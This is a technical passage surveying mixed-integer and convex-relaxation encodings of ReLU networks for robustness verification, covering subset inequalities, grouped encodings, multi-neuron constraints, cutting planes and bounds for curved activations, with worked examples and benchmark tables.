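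The leaky ReLU also gets an ideal formulation when the new limits are substituted into the formula that expresses it through the ReLU. For the maximum of several affine functions of the same inputs, Anderson and colleagues give a similar family and also improve the constants in the ordinary big-M encoding. Tjeng and colleagues bound each function separately. For max(s, t) in the small example, t can be as large as 2 and s as small as −2, so this gives h ≤ s + 4·(1 − δ), where δ = 1 selects s. But t − s = −2·x2 never exceeds 2, so a constant of 2 is enough.

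### Finding a violated inequality

No solver can store 2^784 inequalities. Instead, a solver can start with the big-M encoding, solve the LP, and add only inequalities that the LP solution violates. Each added inequality is called a cutting plane, or cut, and searching for one is called separation.

Separation is easy because each input contributes to the limit on h independently. At a given point, the routine finds the lowest limit by computing the x-term and the δ-term for each input and adding up the smaller ones. If h exceeds this limit, the corresponding inequality is the most violated in the family; otherwise, the point satisfies all 2^n inequalities. The routine takes time proportional to n.

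At the fractional corner x1 = 1, x2 = −1, a = 1, δ = ½, the δ-term is ½ for both inputs. The x-term for x1 is 1 + ½ = 1.5, so the routine keeps the smaller δ-term. The x-term for x2 is −1 + ½ = −½, so the routine keeps the x-term. The kept terms sum to 0, which is less than a = 1, so the point violates the inequality that uses the δ-term for x1 and the x-term for x2, a ≤ x2 + 1.

### Copying the inputs

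An older and more general technique gives an equally tight relaxation with few inequalities but many more variables. The extended formulation splits each input into two parts, xi = x⁰i + x¹i, where x¹i carries the input's value when the neuron is active and x⁰i when it is inactive. The constraints are

- h = Σ wi·x¹i + c·δ, with h ≥ 0
- Σ wi·x⁰i + c·(1 − δ) ≤ 0
- x¹i lies between pi·δ and qi·δ
- x⁰i lies between pi·(1 − δ) and qi·(1 − δ)

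If δ = 1, every x⁰i is 0 and h = z. If δ = 0, every x¹i is 0 and so is h.

The subset inequalities follow from these constraints. The product wi·x¹i is at most wi·qi·δ, which is the δ-term. Since x¹i = xi − x⁰i, it is also at most wi·xi − wi·pi·(1 − δ), which is the x-term. Eliminating the copies leaves one inequality for each way of choosing one of these two upper bounds for every i.

The equation xi = x⁰i + x¹i eliminates one of the two copies, which leaves n extra variables per neuron. In a fully connected network, the number of extra variables grows with the product of the widths of neighbouring layers. A network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 984 continuous variables in the big-M encoding and 89,384 in the extended one. Anderson and colleagues write that such formulations often perform worse than expected in simplex-based branch and bound, probably because their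 block structure makes the LPs degenerate.

### Grouping the inputs

Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) developed a compromise between the two in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*. They divide a neuron's inputs into N groups and apply the extended formulation to the groups, treating each group's weighted sum as a single input. The encoding then needs N extra variables instead of n. Its relaxation is the same as that of the 2^N subset inequalities in which all members of a group get the same kind of term.

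With one group, only the two big-M inequalities remain. With one group per input, the encoding describes the convex hull, the tightest convex relaxation of the neuron over its box of inputs. Splitting a group always makes the relaxation tighter. The table compares the sizes of the encodings for an unstable neuron with 784 inputs. These sizes exclude the inputs, their bounds and the output h, which all the encodings share.

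| Encoding | Extra continuous variables | Binary variables | Constraints | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M | 0 | 1 | 4 inequalities | weakest |
| Two groups | 2 | 1 | 10 inequalities, 1 equation | intermediate |
| Four groups | 4 | 1 | 18 inequalities, 1 equation | intermediate |
| Extended | 784 | 1 | 3,138 inequalities, 1 equation | convex hull |
| Subset inequalities | 0 | 1 | about 10^236 inequalities | convex hull |

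The choice of groups affects the result. Suppose a neuron has weights 1, 1, 100 and 100 and inputs between 0 and 1. Grouping equal weights together adds the limits

h ≤ x1 + x2 + (c + 200)·δ and h ≤ 100·x3 + 100·x4 + (c + 2)·δ.

Pairing each small weight with a large one adds

h ≤ x1 + 100·x3 + (c + 101)·δ and h ≤ x2 + 100·x4 + (c + 101)·δ.

The mixed groups nearly reproduce the separate limits for x3 and x4, but x1 and x2 have little effect on them. They look better in this example because two inputs dominate the neuron. A real neuron usually has more important inputs than there are groups, so Tsay and colleagues sort the weights and group similar ones. In their experiments, this worked better than random or deliberately uneven groups. When the verifier also tightened the bounds with LPs, badly chosen groups performed worse than the big-M encoding.

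A grouped encoding can also use information that the convex hull over a box leaves out. Suppose a second-layer neuron has a and b from the small example in the same group. Interval arithmetic bounds a + b by 4, but an LP over the first layer's triangles bounds it by 3, and the encoding can use the smaller bound directly. To get such bounds, Tsay and colleagues solve up to 2N + 2 LPs per neuron, where N is the number of groups, with a limit of five seconds each. For 200 neurons with four groups each, this is up to 2,000 LPs.

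### Solve times with Gurobi

Anderson and colleagues tested the subset inequalities on a digit classifier with 692 ReLUs. They used Gurobi to find the most by which a randomly chosen wrong digit's score could exceed the correct digit's score when each pixel changes by at most 0.1. They ran 100 instances, each limited to 30 minutes on one processor thread. They then repeated the test on a network of the same design, trained with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights. The table gives geometric mean times, which are less affected by extreme values than ordinary averages.

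| Encoding | Ordinary training | Training with weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M, no cuts | 1,800 s | 1,646 s |
| Big-M, Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Extended, Gurobi's own cuts | 890 s | 1,120 s |
| Big-M, subset inequalities added as cuts | 174 s | 9 s |

On the ordinary network, Gurobi was seven times faster with the subset inequalities than with its own general-purpose cuts. This probably understates the advantage, because 79 of the 100 big-M runs hit the 1,800-second time limit and were counted as taking only that long. With the weight penalty, the ratio rose to 47. The penalty also raised the share of stable neurons from 28% to 73%, but this did not help the extended formulation.

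Anderson and colleagues also tested a second digit classifier, with about 3,600 ReLUs, and let each pixel change by at most 10/256. They computed only the bound at the root of the search tree, where a value below zero would have proved robustness. The plain big-M relaxation gave an average bound of 302 in 3 seconds, and a few rounds of subset inequalities reduced it to 255 in 8 seconds. Gurobi's own cuts reached 290 in 15 seconds and 247 after more than ten minutes. Gurobi could not solve even the first LP of the extended formulation in 30 minutes on any instance. The subset inequalities were clearly the most efficient, but their bound was still far too high to prove robustness.

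Tsay and colleagues compared encodings with two and four groups against the big-M encoding, using the first 100 test images of each dataset and a limit of one hour per instance. In the verification task, Gurobi stopped as soon as it had determined whether a given wrong class could score higher than the correct one. In the worst-case task, it had to find the largest possible lead for the wrong class. The table shows selected results, with times averaged over the instances that all three encodings solved.

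| Task and network | Big-M | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, digits, smaller CNN, change 0.075 | 30 solved, 633 s | 52 solved, 140 s | 42 solved, 282 s |
| Verification, colour images, smaller CNN, change 0.01 | 98 solved, 119 s | 100 solved, 26 s | 100 solved, 45 s |
| Verification, colour images, larger CNN, change 0.01 | 40 solved, 744 s | 72 solved, 176 s | 35 solved, 1,041 s |
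| Worst case, digits, two layers of 100 | 38 solved, 1,587 s | 59 solved, 588 s | 48 solved, 1,085 s |
| Worst case, colour images, two layers of 100 | 62 solved, 1,982 s | 69 solved, 1,083 s | 85 solved, 753 s |

Across all eight verification settings, the solver solved 552 of 800 instances with two groups, 470 with four groups and 451 with the big-M encoding. Most of the gain therefore came from the first two extra variables per neuron. On the larger colour-image network, it solved fewer instances with four groups than with the big-M encoding, although the four-group relaxation is tighter. Easy instances need few branch-and-bound nodes, so they benefit more from smaller LPs than from tighter ones. On the colour-image network with two layers of 100 neurons, four groups performed better than two, but performance fell again from about seven groups.

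In the verification runs, Tsay and colleagues switched off Gurobi's own cuts for the grouped encodings but not for the big-M encoding, which complicates the comparison. They report that switching them off for big-M as well helped on some problems and hurt on others.

Tsay and colleagues also added subset inequalities to all the encodings, varying how often Gurobi searched for them. This helped at some frequencies, but the grouped encodings still outperformed the big-M encoding at its best frequency. Searching for the inequalities takes little time for one neuron, but the solver may have to repeat the search for every neuron at thousands of nodes. Tsay and colleagues cite an earlier verifier that worked best when it added cuts at fewer than 0.025% of the nodes.

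### The convex relaxation barrier

A tighter relaxation matters even more for incomplete verifiers, which can't compensate for a loose bound by branching. In 2019, most of them used the triangle relaxation or a looser one. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* examines how much these verifiers could improve if they solved their relaxations exactly.

The paper's framework covers methods that replace each activation h = σ(z) with convex bounds on h in terms of z, including CROWN, DeepPoly and several similar bound-propagation methods. The best possible method of this kind uses the tightest convex bounds for every activation, which for the ReLU are the triangle relaxation, and solves the resulting convex program exactly.

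Some verifiers instead work with the dual problem, which uses a multiplier to penalize violations of each constraint. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. The paper proves that the same limit applies to the dual of the original problem, which keeps the exact activations instead of replacing the ReLU with a triangle. The best bound from this dual equals the bound from the best convex relaxation. The result holds for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activations, including max pooling if the pooling windows don't overlap.

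The paper measured this limit by solving the LPs exactly for a range of digit and colour-image networks, with both ordinary and robust training. The computation took more than 22 years of processor time. The largest change per pixel that the LP could prove safe for an image was only slightly larger than the change that a fast dual method could already prove safe. The smallest change with which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest that the LP could prove safe.

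Part of this gap may come from adversarial examples that the attack missed. But another comparison, of the share of images on which a network can fail, included exact results from a MILP verifier, and the LP failed to close most of the gap there too. This suggests that solving the triangle relaxation faster or more accurately would not have helped much.

The paper excludes some convex methods from the barrier, namely semidefinite relaxations, bounds based on how quickly the output can change, and the encodings of Anderson and colleagues. It also excludes methods that combine a relaxation with search.

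### Tight relaxations without a binary variable

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, showed that an incomplete verifier can pass the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time. A relaxation that refers to the inputs only through the pre-activation variable z cannot be tighter than the triangle, so they remove z and describe the convex hull directly in terms of the neuron's output h and the inputs x1, …, xn.

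Without δ, the inequalities take a different form. Let ℓ(I) be the value of z when the inputs in a subset I are at pi and all others are at qi. Adding an input to I can only reduce ℓ(I). The relaxation has one upper limit for each subset I and further input j such that ℓ(I) ≥ 0 but adding j to I makes the value negative:

h ≤ Σ wi·(xi − pi) + ℓ(I)·(xj − pj)/(qj − pj), with the sum over the inputs in I.

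For the neuron a, ℓ is 2 for the empty set, 0 for either input alone and −2 for both together. Only the two single-input subsets meet the condition, and they give a ≤ x1 + 1 and a ≤ x2 + 1. With 784 non-zero weights, the number of inequalities is between 784 and about 10^237, depending on the weights and ranges.

A simple procedure again finds the lowest limit at a given point. It sorts the inputs by how far each has moved from pi towards qi and adds them to I in that order until the next one, which becomes j, would make ℓ negative. Another version avoids the sorting and takes time proportional to n.

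Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this result. OptC2V solves an LP and adds violated inequalities as needed. FastC2V propagates bounds and can replace the triangle's upper line with one of the new inequalities. In the small example, ordinary propagation gives y ≤ x1 + 2, which has a maximum of 3 at x1 = 1. At the point (1, 0), FastC2V selects a ≤ x2 + 1 for one neuron and b ≤ 1 − x2 for the other. Substituting these bounds gives y ≤ 2 without solving an LP.

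On a standard set of benchmark networks, FastC2V verified more images than an exact LP solver with triangle relaxations at every neuron. No method subject to the barrier can do better than that LP solver. The two verifiers were also competitive with slower methods of the time, including kPoly, which uses constraints on several neurons at once, and in several cases they verified more images.

A verifier can also use all the inequalities without an LP solver by working in the dual problem, where each inequality has its own variable and nearly all of these variables can stay at zero. An active-set solver starts from the big-M solution, stores only a few non-zero variables, and uses the separation routine to decide which to add next. De Palma and colleagues developed this approach in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021). The method produces bounds instead of a complete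 encoding, so a verifier has to combine it with branch and bound to decide every instance.

### Why big-M remains common

The tighter encodings have not replaced big-M in general use. Fang and Serra's October 2026 tutorial, *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, still presents big-M and indicator constraints as the two ways to model a ReLU. It recommends smaller and sparser networks to reduce solve times.

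The big-M encoding is reasonable for small problems. Zhao, Tsay and Kronqvist (2023) chose it in *Model-based feature selection for neural networks*, although two of them had helped develop the grouped encoding. Their networks had two hidden layers of at most 20 neurons, and Gurobi solved each problem in under 15 seconds on a laptop. They note that big-M tends to do relatively well on simple problems, while the grouped encoding often gives large speed-ups on harder ones.

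Groups are also more convenient than subset inequalities, because the user writes down the whole encoding in advance. Adding subset inequalities requires code that runs inside the solver during the search, and Anderson and colleagues had little control over when Gurobi called theirs. The published speed-ups were measured with Gurobi 7.5 and 9.1, and later versions may find better cuts on their own.

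### A limit for single-neuron encodings

An ideal formulation of each neuron does not make the encoding of the whole network ideal. The other output of the small example, y' = a + b − x1, has a true maximum of 1, but the triangle relaxation and the subset inequalities both give an upper bound of 2. The LP reaches 2 at the centre of the square, with a = b = 1 and both binary variables at ½.

Any convex relaxation of the first neuron must allow a = 1 at the centre, because the centre is the midpoint of (−1, −1) and (1, 1), where a is 0 and 2 respectively. Any convex relaxation of the second neuron must also allow b = 1 there, because the centre is the midpoint of (−1, 1) and (1, −1), where b is 0 and 2. However, the network produces large values of a and b together only when x1 is large. The inequality a + b ≤ x1 + 1 would exclude the false solution and give the exact bound y' ≤ 1, but it does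 not follow from any convex relaxations that treat the two neurons separately.

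## Constraints that join several neurons

The missing inequality, a + b ≤ x1 + 1, follows from the values of a + b at the four corners of the input square.

| Corner (x1, x2) | s | t | a + b | x1 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two sides are equal at every corner of the square, and any other point is a weighted average of the corners. Since a + b is a convex function of the inputs, its value at such a point is at most the same weighted average of its corner values. x1 + 1 is linear, so its value equals that average. The inequality therefore holds on the whole square.

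Subtracting x1 gives y' ≤ 1, whereas the triangle relaxation and the ideal formulation of each neuron both give y' ≤ 2. The joint inequality also makes the separate upper limits on a and b redundant. Since b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x1 − x2, it implies a ≤ x1 + 1 and a ≤ x2 + 1, which are the subset inequalities for a. The same argument works for b.

Checking corners is impractical for larger networks, since the allowed changes to a digit image form a box with 2^784 corners. The corner values of a sum of ReLUs also rarely lie on a single plane, although they do in this example.

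### The convex hull of a small group

Singh and colleagues introduced the first multi-neuron relaxation, k-ReLU, in 2019. It takes k unstable neurons from one layer and computes the convex hull of their possible inputs and outputs:

1. Enclose the possible inputs of the group in a region with flat sides.
2. Cut the region wherever one of the inputs is zero, so that every ReLU is linear on each piece.
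3. Append the k outputs to each corner of each piece, which gives points in 2k dimensions.
4. Compute the inequalities that describe the convex hull of these points.

In the small example, the inputs s and t fill the diamond |s| + |t| ≤ 2. Cutting it along s = 0 and t = 0 adds the centre to its four corners. With the outputs appended, the points (s, t, a, b) are (2, 0, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0, 2), (−2, 0, 0, 0), (0, −2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0). Five points in general position in four dimensions have a convex hull with five flat sides:

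- a ≥ 0 and a ≥ s
- b ≥ 0 and b ≥ t
- a + b ≤ (s + t)/2 + 1

Since (s + t)/2 = x1, the last of these is the joint inequality again.

Step 1 matters as much as the grouping. If the only bounds are that s and t each lie in [−2, 2], the verifier has to allow s = t = 2, where a + b = 4 and the joint inequality fails. Over a box, the separate triangles already give the convex hull, so the verifier also needs limits on combinations such as s + t and s − t.

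PRIMA, a successor to k-ReLU, limits every nonzero combination of the group's inputs with coefficients −1, 0 and 1, which gives 3^k − 1 limits for a group of k neurons. For the two inputs s and t, the resulting eight limits describe the diamond exactly. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, work through the same diamond with one input limited to 1.2. They obtain the same joint inequality and one extra line, the top edge of the triangle for the neuron whose input is limited to 1.2.

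### The price of a larger group

The table shows how the work grows with the group size k. The second column gives the number of possible groups in a layer of 100 unstable neurons.

| k | Possible groups | Limits on the inputs | Pieces | Dimensions of the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 26 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 80 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 242 | 32 | 10 |

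An exact convex hull of v points in 2k dimensions can take time proportional to v^k, and v grows with k. Müller and colleagues write that this heavily limits how many groups k-ReLU can process and how large they can be.

PRIMA computes the hulls faster in two ways. It appends the outputs one at a time and merges pieces after each step, so most of the computation is in fewer than 2k dimensions. It also replaces the exact hull with an approximation that always contains it. The approximation is exact in up to three dimensions. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of input constraints instead of exponentially, and in the hardest cases it was about a hundred times faster than the exact method.

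PRIMA typically uses groups of three to five neurons but does not try every group. It divides the layer into sets and, within each set, picks groups that share only a few neurons with one another. With sets of 20, for example, a layer of 100 neurons has at most 5,700 groups of three, and the limit on overlap reduces that number further.

PRIMA could process up to a hundred times as many groups of neurons as earlier methods. It verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods did on ReLU networks, up to 30% more on sigmoid networks, and up to 34% more on tanh networks. It also verified an autonomous-driving steering network with more than 100,000 neurons in a few minutes.

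The verifier then has to solve an LP that contains all these inequalities. The triangle relaxations of 100 ReLUs take 300 rows. If 1,000 groups of neurons contribute five inequalities each, they add 5,000 rows, and a verifier that branches has to include those rows in the LP at every node.

### What joint constraints cannot express

With unlimited computing power, a verifier could treat a whole layer as one group and compute its exact convex hull. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that a convex relaxation would still be incomplete.

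Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer with the outputs

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5) and u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

Later layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2), but never their midpoint (1, 1), because u1 + u2 is at most 1 whenever both outputs are positive. The true minimum of the final output is therefore 1. Every convex relaxation of the first layer contains (1, 1), where the final output is 0. Constraints on the later layers cannot exclude this point, because each one only relates a single layer's outputs to its inputs. The relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of 0 or less, and larger output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

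Constraints that span several layers solve the problem only if they span the whole network. For constraints that span any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which the relaxation fails. They insert enough layers that simply copy their input that no single constraint reaches from the first part of the network to the second. The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks. They conclude that the convex relaxation barrier applies to all convex relaxations, not only those that treat neurons one at a time.

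Joint constraints still have an advantage if the designer can choose which network represents a function. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) examines which functions have at least one network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. For functions of one input, such a network exists for every convex piecewise linear function under the triangle and DeepPoly relaxations. Under multi-neuron relaxations, one exists for every continuous piecewise linear function, and it needs only a single layer. Mao and colleagues extend the multi-neuron result to any number of inputs, using whole-layer hulls. Their proof appends layers that clip the output to its exact range, so constructing the network requires knowing the range that a verifier would have to compute.

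They also study max(x1, x2) on the unit square, written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. k-ReLU gives the same bound because the network has only one unstable neuron, which leaves k-ReLU nothing to group. Adding the inequality ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2 gives the exact maximum of 1. Mao and colleagues count this inequality as a multi-neuron constraint because it refers to a second, stable neuron that passes x2 through the layer. But it is also one of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' inequalities for a single neuron, so the improvement comes from using the neuron's inputs and does not require joining two outputs.

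Since no convex relaxation is complete, a complete verifier also has to search. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, branch and bound needs no more subproblems with whole-layer hulls than with a single-neuron relaxation, and they give an example where it needs exponentially fewer than with DeepPoly. The theorem assumes that the verifier computes exact bounds and that the single-neuron version splits until every neuron is stable, but in practice verifiers stop as soon as a bound proves the property. The theorem also counts only the subproblems, each of which would take far longer to solve with a whole-layer hull.

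Mao and colleagues recommend using joint constraints inside branch and bound. MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS all combine branching with constraints on several neurons, so Mao and colleagues are not quite right when they write that all existing branch-and-bound methods use single-neuron relaxations.

### Cuts from a MILP solver

MILP solvers generate their own cutting planes from the requirement that the binary variables be 0 or 1. A cut may combine inputs, outputs and binary variables from any layer, so it can join neurons that no fixed grouping would put together. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) presents GCP-CROWN, which passes the problem to a MILP solver, collects the solver's cuts and uses them in bound propagation on a GPU.

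Bound propagation has no list of constraints to which one could add a row, so each cut enters through a multiplier β ≥ 0. Take a + b ≤ x1 + 1 as the cut. The difference x1 + 1 − a − b is never negative, so adding β times this difference to y' = a + b − x1 gives a valid upper bound:

y' ≤ (1 − β)·(a + b − x1) + β.

CROWN's upper lines give a + b − x1 ≤ 2, so the bound is 2 − β for β between 0 and 1. With β = 0, the cut has no effect and the bound is 2. As the optimiser raises β to 1, the bound falls to the true maximum of 1. GCP-CROWN optimises the multipliers and the slopes of the lower lines together by gradient steps, so a cut adds one number to optimise and no LP to solve.

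Finding the cuts is the slow step. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) notes that on a large network the MILP solver may return no cuts before the time limit.

### Cuts from solved branches

BICCOS, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, gets its cuts from the search itself. When branch and bound closes a subproblem, it has shown that a certain combination of ReLU phases cannot violate the property. Let P be the neurons that the subproblem fixed as active and N those it fixed as inactive. The cut

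(sum of δ over P) − (sum of δ over N) ≤ |P| − 1

excludes exactly this combination of phases. For example, if the verifier closes the subproblem where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, the cut is δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1.

The cut excludes the same combination as a clause that PICID learns, but it also restricts fractional values. For instance, it rules out δ1 = δ3 = 0.4, so it can improve a subproblem's bound before the search has split on either neuron. A SAT solver can use the corresponding clause only after the search has fixed one of the two phases.

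In an ordinary search, however, these cuts are usually useless. Suppose the verifier wants to prove y ≤ 2.5 in the small example and splits on s. It proves the bound for s ≤ 0, where y = b ≤ 2, and this gives the cut δ1 ≥ 1. The only subproblem left has s ≥ 0, where δ1 is already 1, so the cut adds nothing.

BICCOS addresses this problem in two ways:

- It shortens the cuts. After closing a subproblem, it drops the splits that contributed least to the bound and computes the bound again. If the bound still proves the property, the shorter cut is valid and excludes more. BICCOS repeats this until the proof fails, so each shortening costs at least one extra bound computation.
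- It briefly grows several shallow trees before the main search. Cuts from one tree hold in all the others. In the small example, a second tree that splits on t closes the half with t ≤ 0 and gives δ2 ≥ 1. In the first tree, the open subproblem then has both neurons active, so y = 2·x1 ≤ 2 and it closes without another split.

BICCOS also explores subproblems near the root first, because they have fewer splits and so give shorter cuts. All subproblems share one set of cuts.

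Zhou and colleagues compared BICCOS with GCP-CROWN and with β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound method that uses no cuts. All three ran in the same tool with the same rule for choosing splits. The table gives the number of verified instances and the average time for four sets from the annual competition.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20, 23 s | 25, 32 s | 26, 60 s |
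| cifar100-tinyimagenet-2022 | 70, 18 s | 69, 19 s | 72, 13 s |
| cifar100-2024 | 119, 15 s | 119, 19 s | 125, 13 s |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135, 29 s | 134, 32 s | 140, 14 s |

The MILP solver's cuts clearly helped on oval22, which has the smaller networks, but not on the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks, which have between 14.4 and 31.6 million parameters. BICCOS gained five or six instances on each of the two 2024 sets. With only its own cuts, BICCOS verified 73.3% of the oval22 instances, while GCP-CROWN verified 83.3% with the MILP solver's cuts. BICCOS reached 86.7% there by using both kinds of cut, which it does by default when the network is small enough.

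Taking cuts from several trees instead of one made little difference by itself. It improved the result on two of ten benchmarks, left four unchanged and made four slightly worse. Most of the gain over β-CROWN came from the inferred and shortened cuts. On a digit classifier, these raised the share of verified images from 71% to 76.5%, the upper limit set by attacks.

Zhou and colleagues also list published results for MN-BaB. On one colour-image network, it verified 42.5% of the images in an average of 68 seconds, with a time limit of 600 seconds per image. With a limit of 200 seconds, β-CROWN verified 45.5% without joint constraints and GCP-CROWN verified 48.5%, both in an average of 5 seconds. On this network, joint constraints were worth using only when the verifier could still process each node quickly.

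### Joint constraints for a few neurons in Marabou

A verifier can also keep the number of joint constraints small from the start. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, published in May 2026, Shmuel and Katz add these constraints to Marabou for only two or three neurons at a time. The method runs once, before the search, because repeating it at later nodes would take too long. Marabou uses DeepPoly at those nodes instead.

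The method starts with DeepPoly bounds and gives each unstable neuron a score, adapted from a heuristic for choosing splits, that estimates the range of the output after a split on that neuron. It then picks the layer with the highest total score and takes the highest-scoring neurons from it. For two neurons with inputs z1 and z2 and outputs h1 and h2, the new inequalities have the form

ε1·(h1 − w1·z1) + ε2·(h2 − w2·z2) ≤ c.

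Each ε is −1, 0 or 1, and at least two of them are non-zero. For d neurons, there are 3^d − 2d − 1 such choices, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. The method uses each choice twice, once with the slopes w of the neurons' upper lines and once with those of their lower lines, so a pair of neurons gives eight inequalities.

The remaining task is to find the smallest valid constant c. In the small example, the upper lines have slope ½, and one of the inequalities is

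(a − s/2) + (b − t/2) ≤ c.

Each bracket is at most 1, so bounding them separately gives c = 2. The method instead fixes the phases of both neurons and bounds the sum in each of the four cases. The sum is then x1, x2, −x2 or −x1, and its maximum is 1 in each case. The constant c is the largest of these maxima, so c = 1, which gives a + b ≤ x1 + 1 again.

On real networks, the method finds c by gradient steps on a dual problem. For each inequality, it solves one such problem without fixing any phases and one for each combination of phases. With two-piece activations, a pair of neurons requires 40 optimisations, three neurons require 360 and four require 2,448. Shmuel and Katz stop at three because the number grows so quickly. An LP solver then uses the new inequalities to tighten the bounds throughout the network, and the procedure repeats up to ten times.

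In the paper's small example, the property holds if the output is never negative. DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −0.15, which is too low to prove this. Adding eight joint inequalities for one pair of neurons raises the bound to 0.1, which proves the property. Adding four more for a pair in another layer leaves the bound at 0.1.

Shmuel and Katz tested the method on 344 robustness queries about digit classifiers with 280 to 800 hidden neurons. They compared it with ordinary Marabou, which uses only DeepPoly, and with a version that generates joint constraints for nearly all unstable neurons. The time limit was 14,100 seconds (almost four hours) on dual-core machines. Each entry gives the number of queries solved and their average solving time.

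| Activations (network) | Queries | Few neurons | DeepPoly only | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU (5 layers of 100) | 100 | 100, 67 s | 97, 129 s | 40, 5,003 s |
| Leaky ReLU (8 layers of 100) | 100 | 98, 294 s | 33, 501 s | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU (14 layers of 28) | 36 | 29, 1,321 s | 26, 16 s | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18, 6,138 s | 18, 6,742 s | 0 |
| All piecewise linear | 272 | 245 | 174 | 40 |
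| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 29, 54 s | 10, 46 s | 36, 6,485 s |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 27, 22 s | 18, 19 s | 18, 50 s |
| All others | 72 | 56 | 28 | 54 |

(The paper's running text gives 156 instead of 174 for DeepPoly, but the results for the four networks add up to 174, which also fits the 40% improvement it reports.)

With constraints that join a few neurons, Marabou solved 71 more piecewise-linear queries than with DeepPoly alone. The network with eight layers of 100 neurons accounted for 65 of them. On the other three networks combined, Marabou solved 147 queries with the constraints and 141 without them. The average times are hard to compare because each method solved a different set of queries. On the 14-layer network, the average was higher with the constraints partly because it included queries that DeepPoly alone didn't solve. Many easy queries also took longer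 with the constraints, since DeepPoly's bounds were already enough to solve them.

Generating constraints that cover nearly all neurons usually took too long. A larger network has more constraints, and each one takes longer to optimise. Shmuel and Katz built the full-coverage version themselves from the same components, and they did not test PRIMA or k-ReLU, so the experiment does not show that those methods would also have failed.

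Further tests separated the effect of the joint constraints from that of the LP tightening. A closely related LP method without joint constraints solved 194 of the 344 queries, slightly fewer than DeepPoly's 202. Marabou solved 273 with joint constraints for randomly chosen neurons and 301 with neurons chosen by the scoring rule. On the three leaky-ReLU networks and the sigmoid network, random choice did as well as the scoring rule. A single round of the procedure solved 298 queries, so repeating it added little.

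The network with bilinear and softmax layers is the exception. (A bilinear layer multiplies neurons together, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.) Full coverage solved all 36 of its queries, although it took almost half the time limit on average. The scoring rule solved 29, while random choice solved 10, no more than DeepPoly. The choice of neurons evidently matters a great deal on this network, and full coverage avoids that choice. The low average times of the other methods suggest that they either solved a query quickly because the initial bounds were good, or never finished the search.

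Shmuel and Katz do not explain the exception. It may occur because products and softmax have no linear pieces. Splitting therefore does not make their relaxations exact, as it does for a ReLU, and the verifier may depend more on its initial bounds. However, the sigmoid also has no linear pieces, and full coverage solved only 18 queries on the sigmoid network, the same number as DeepPoly.

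## Encoding sigmoid, tanh, GELU and softmax

Every exact encoding so far requires an activation with a finite number of linear pieces. Sigmoid, tanh, GELU and softmax are curved, so a verifier has to enclose them in linear constraints, which can follow the curve loosely or closely.

The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. Tanh is the same curve rescaled to run from −1 to 1, since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. GELU, common in language models and vision transformers, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Softmax exponentiates each input score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials.

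### A piecewise-linear substitute

No MILP can encode the sigmoid exactly. Fixing the integer variables leaves only linear constraints, so the allowed pairs (z, h) form a convex region. In an exact encoding, every such region would have to lie on the sigmoid's graph, which contains no straight segment. Each region could therefore be at most a single point, and finitely many points cannot cover the whole graph.

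The usual substitute is a piecewise-linear function p that joins points on the curve by chords, together with a proven limit e on its error. The encoding then requires

p(z) − e ≤ h ≤ p(z) + e.

This band contains every true pair (z, h), so the encoding can produce false counterexamples but not false proofs.

On a segment of width w, a chord differs from a smooth function f by at most w²·max|f''|/8. For the sigmoid, max|f''| is 1/(6√3), or about 0.096. If the pre-activation bounds are −6 and 6 and the encoding uses N equal segments, then w = 12/N and the error is at most 1.73/N². Keeping this bound below 0.01 therefore takes 14 segments, and keeping it below 0.001 takes 42. Using shorter segments where the curve bends most and longer ones elsewhere would reduce both segment counts by roughly 40%.

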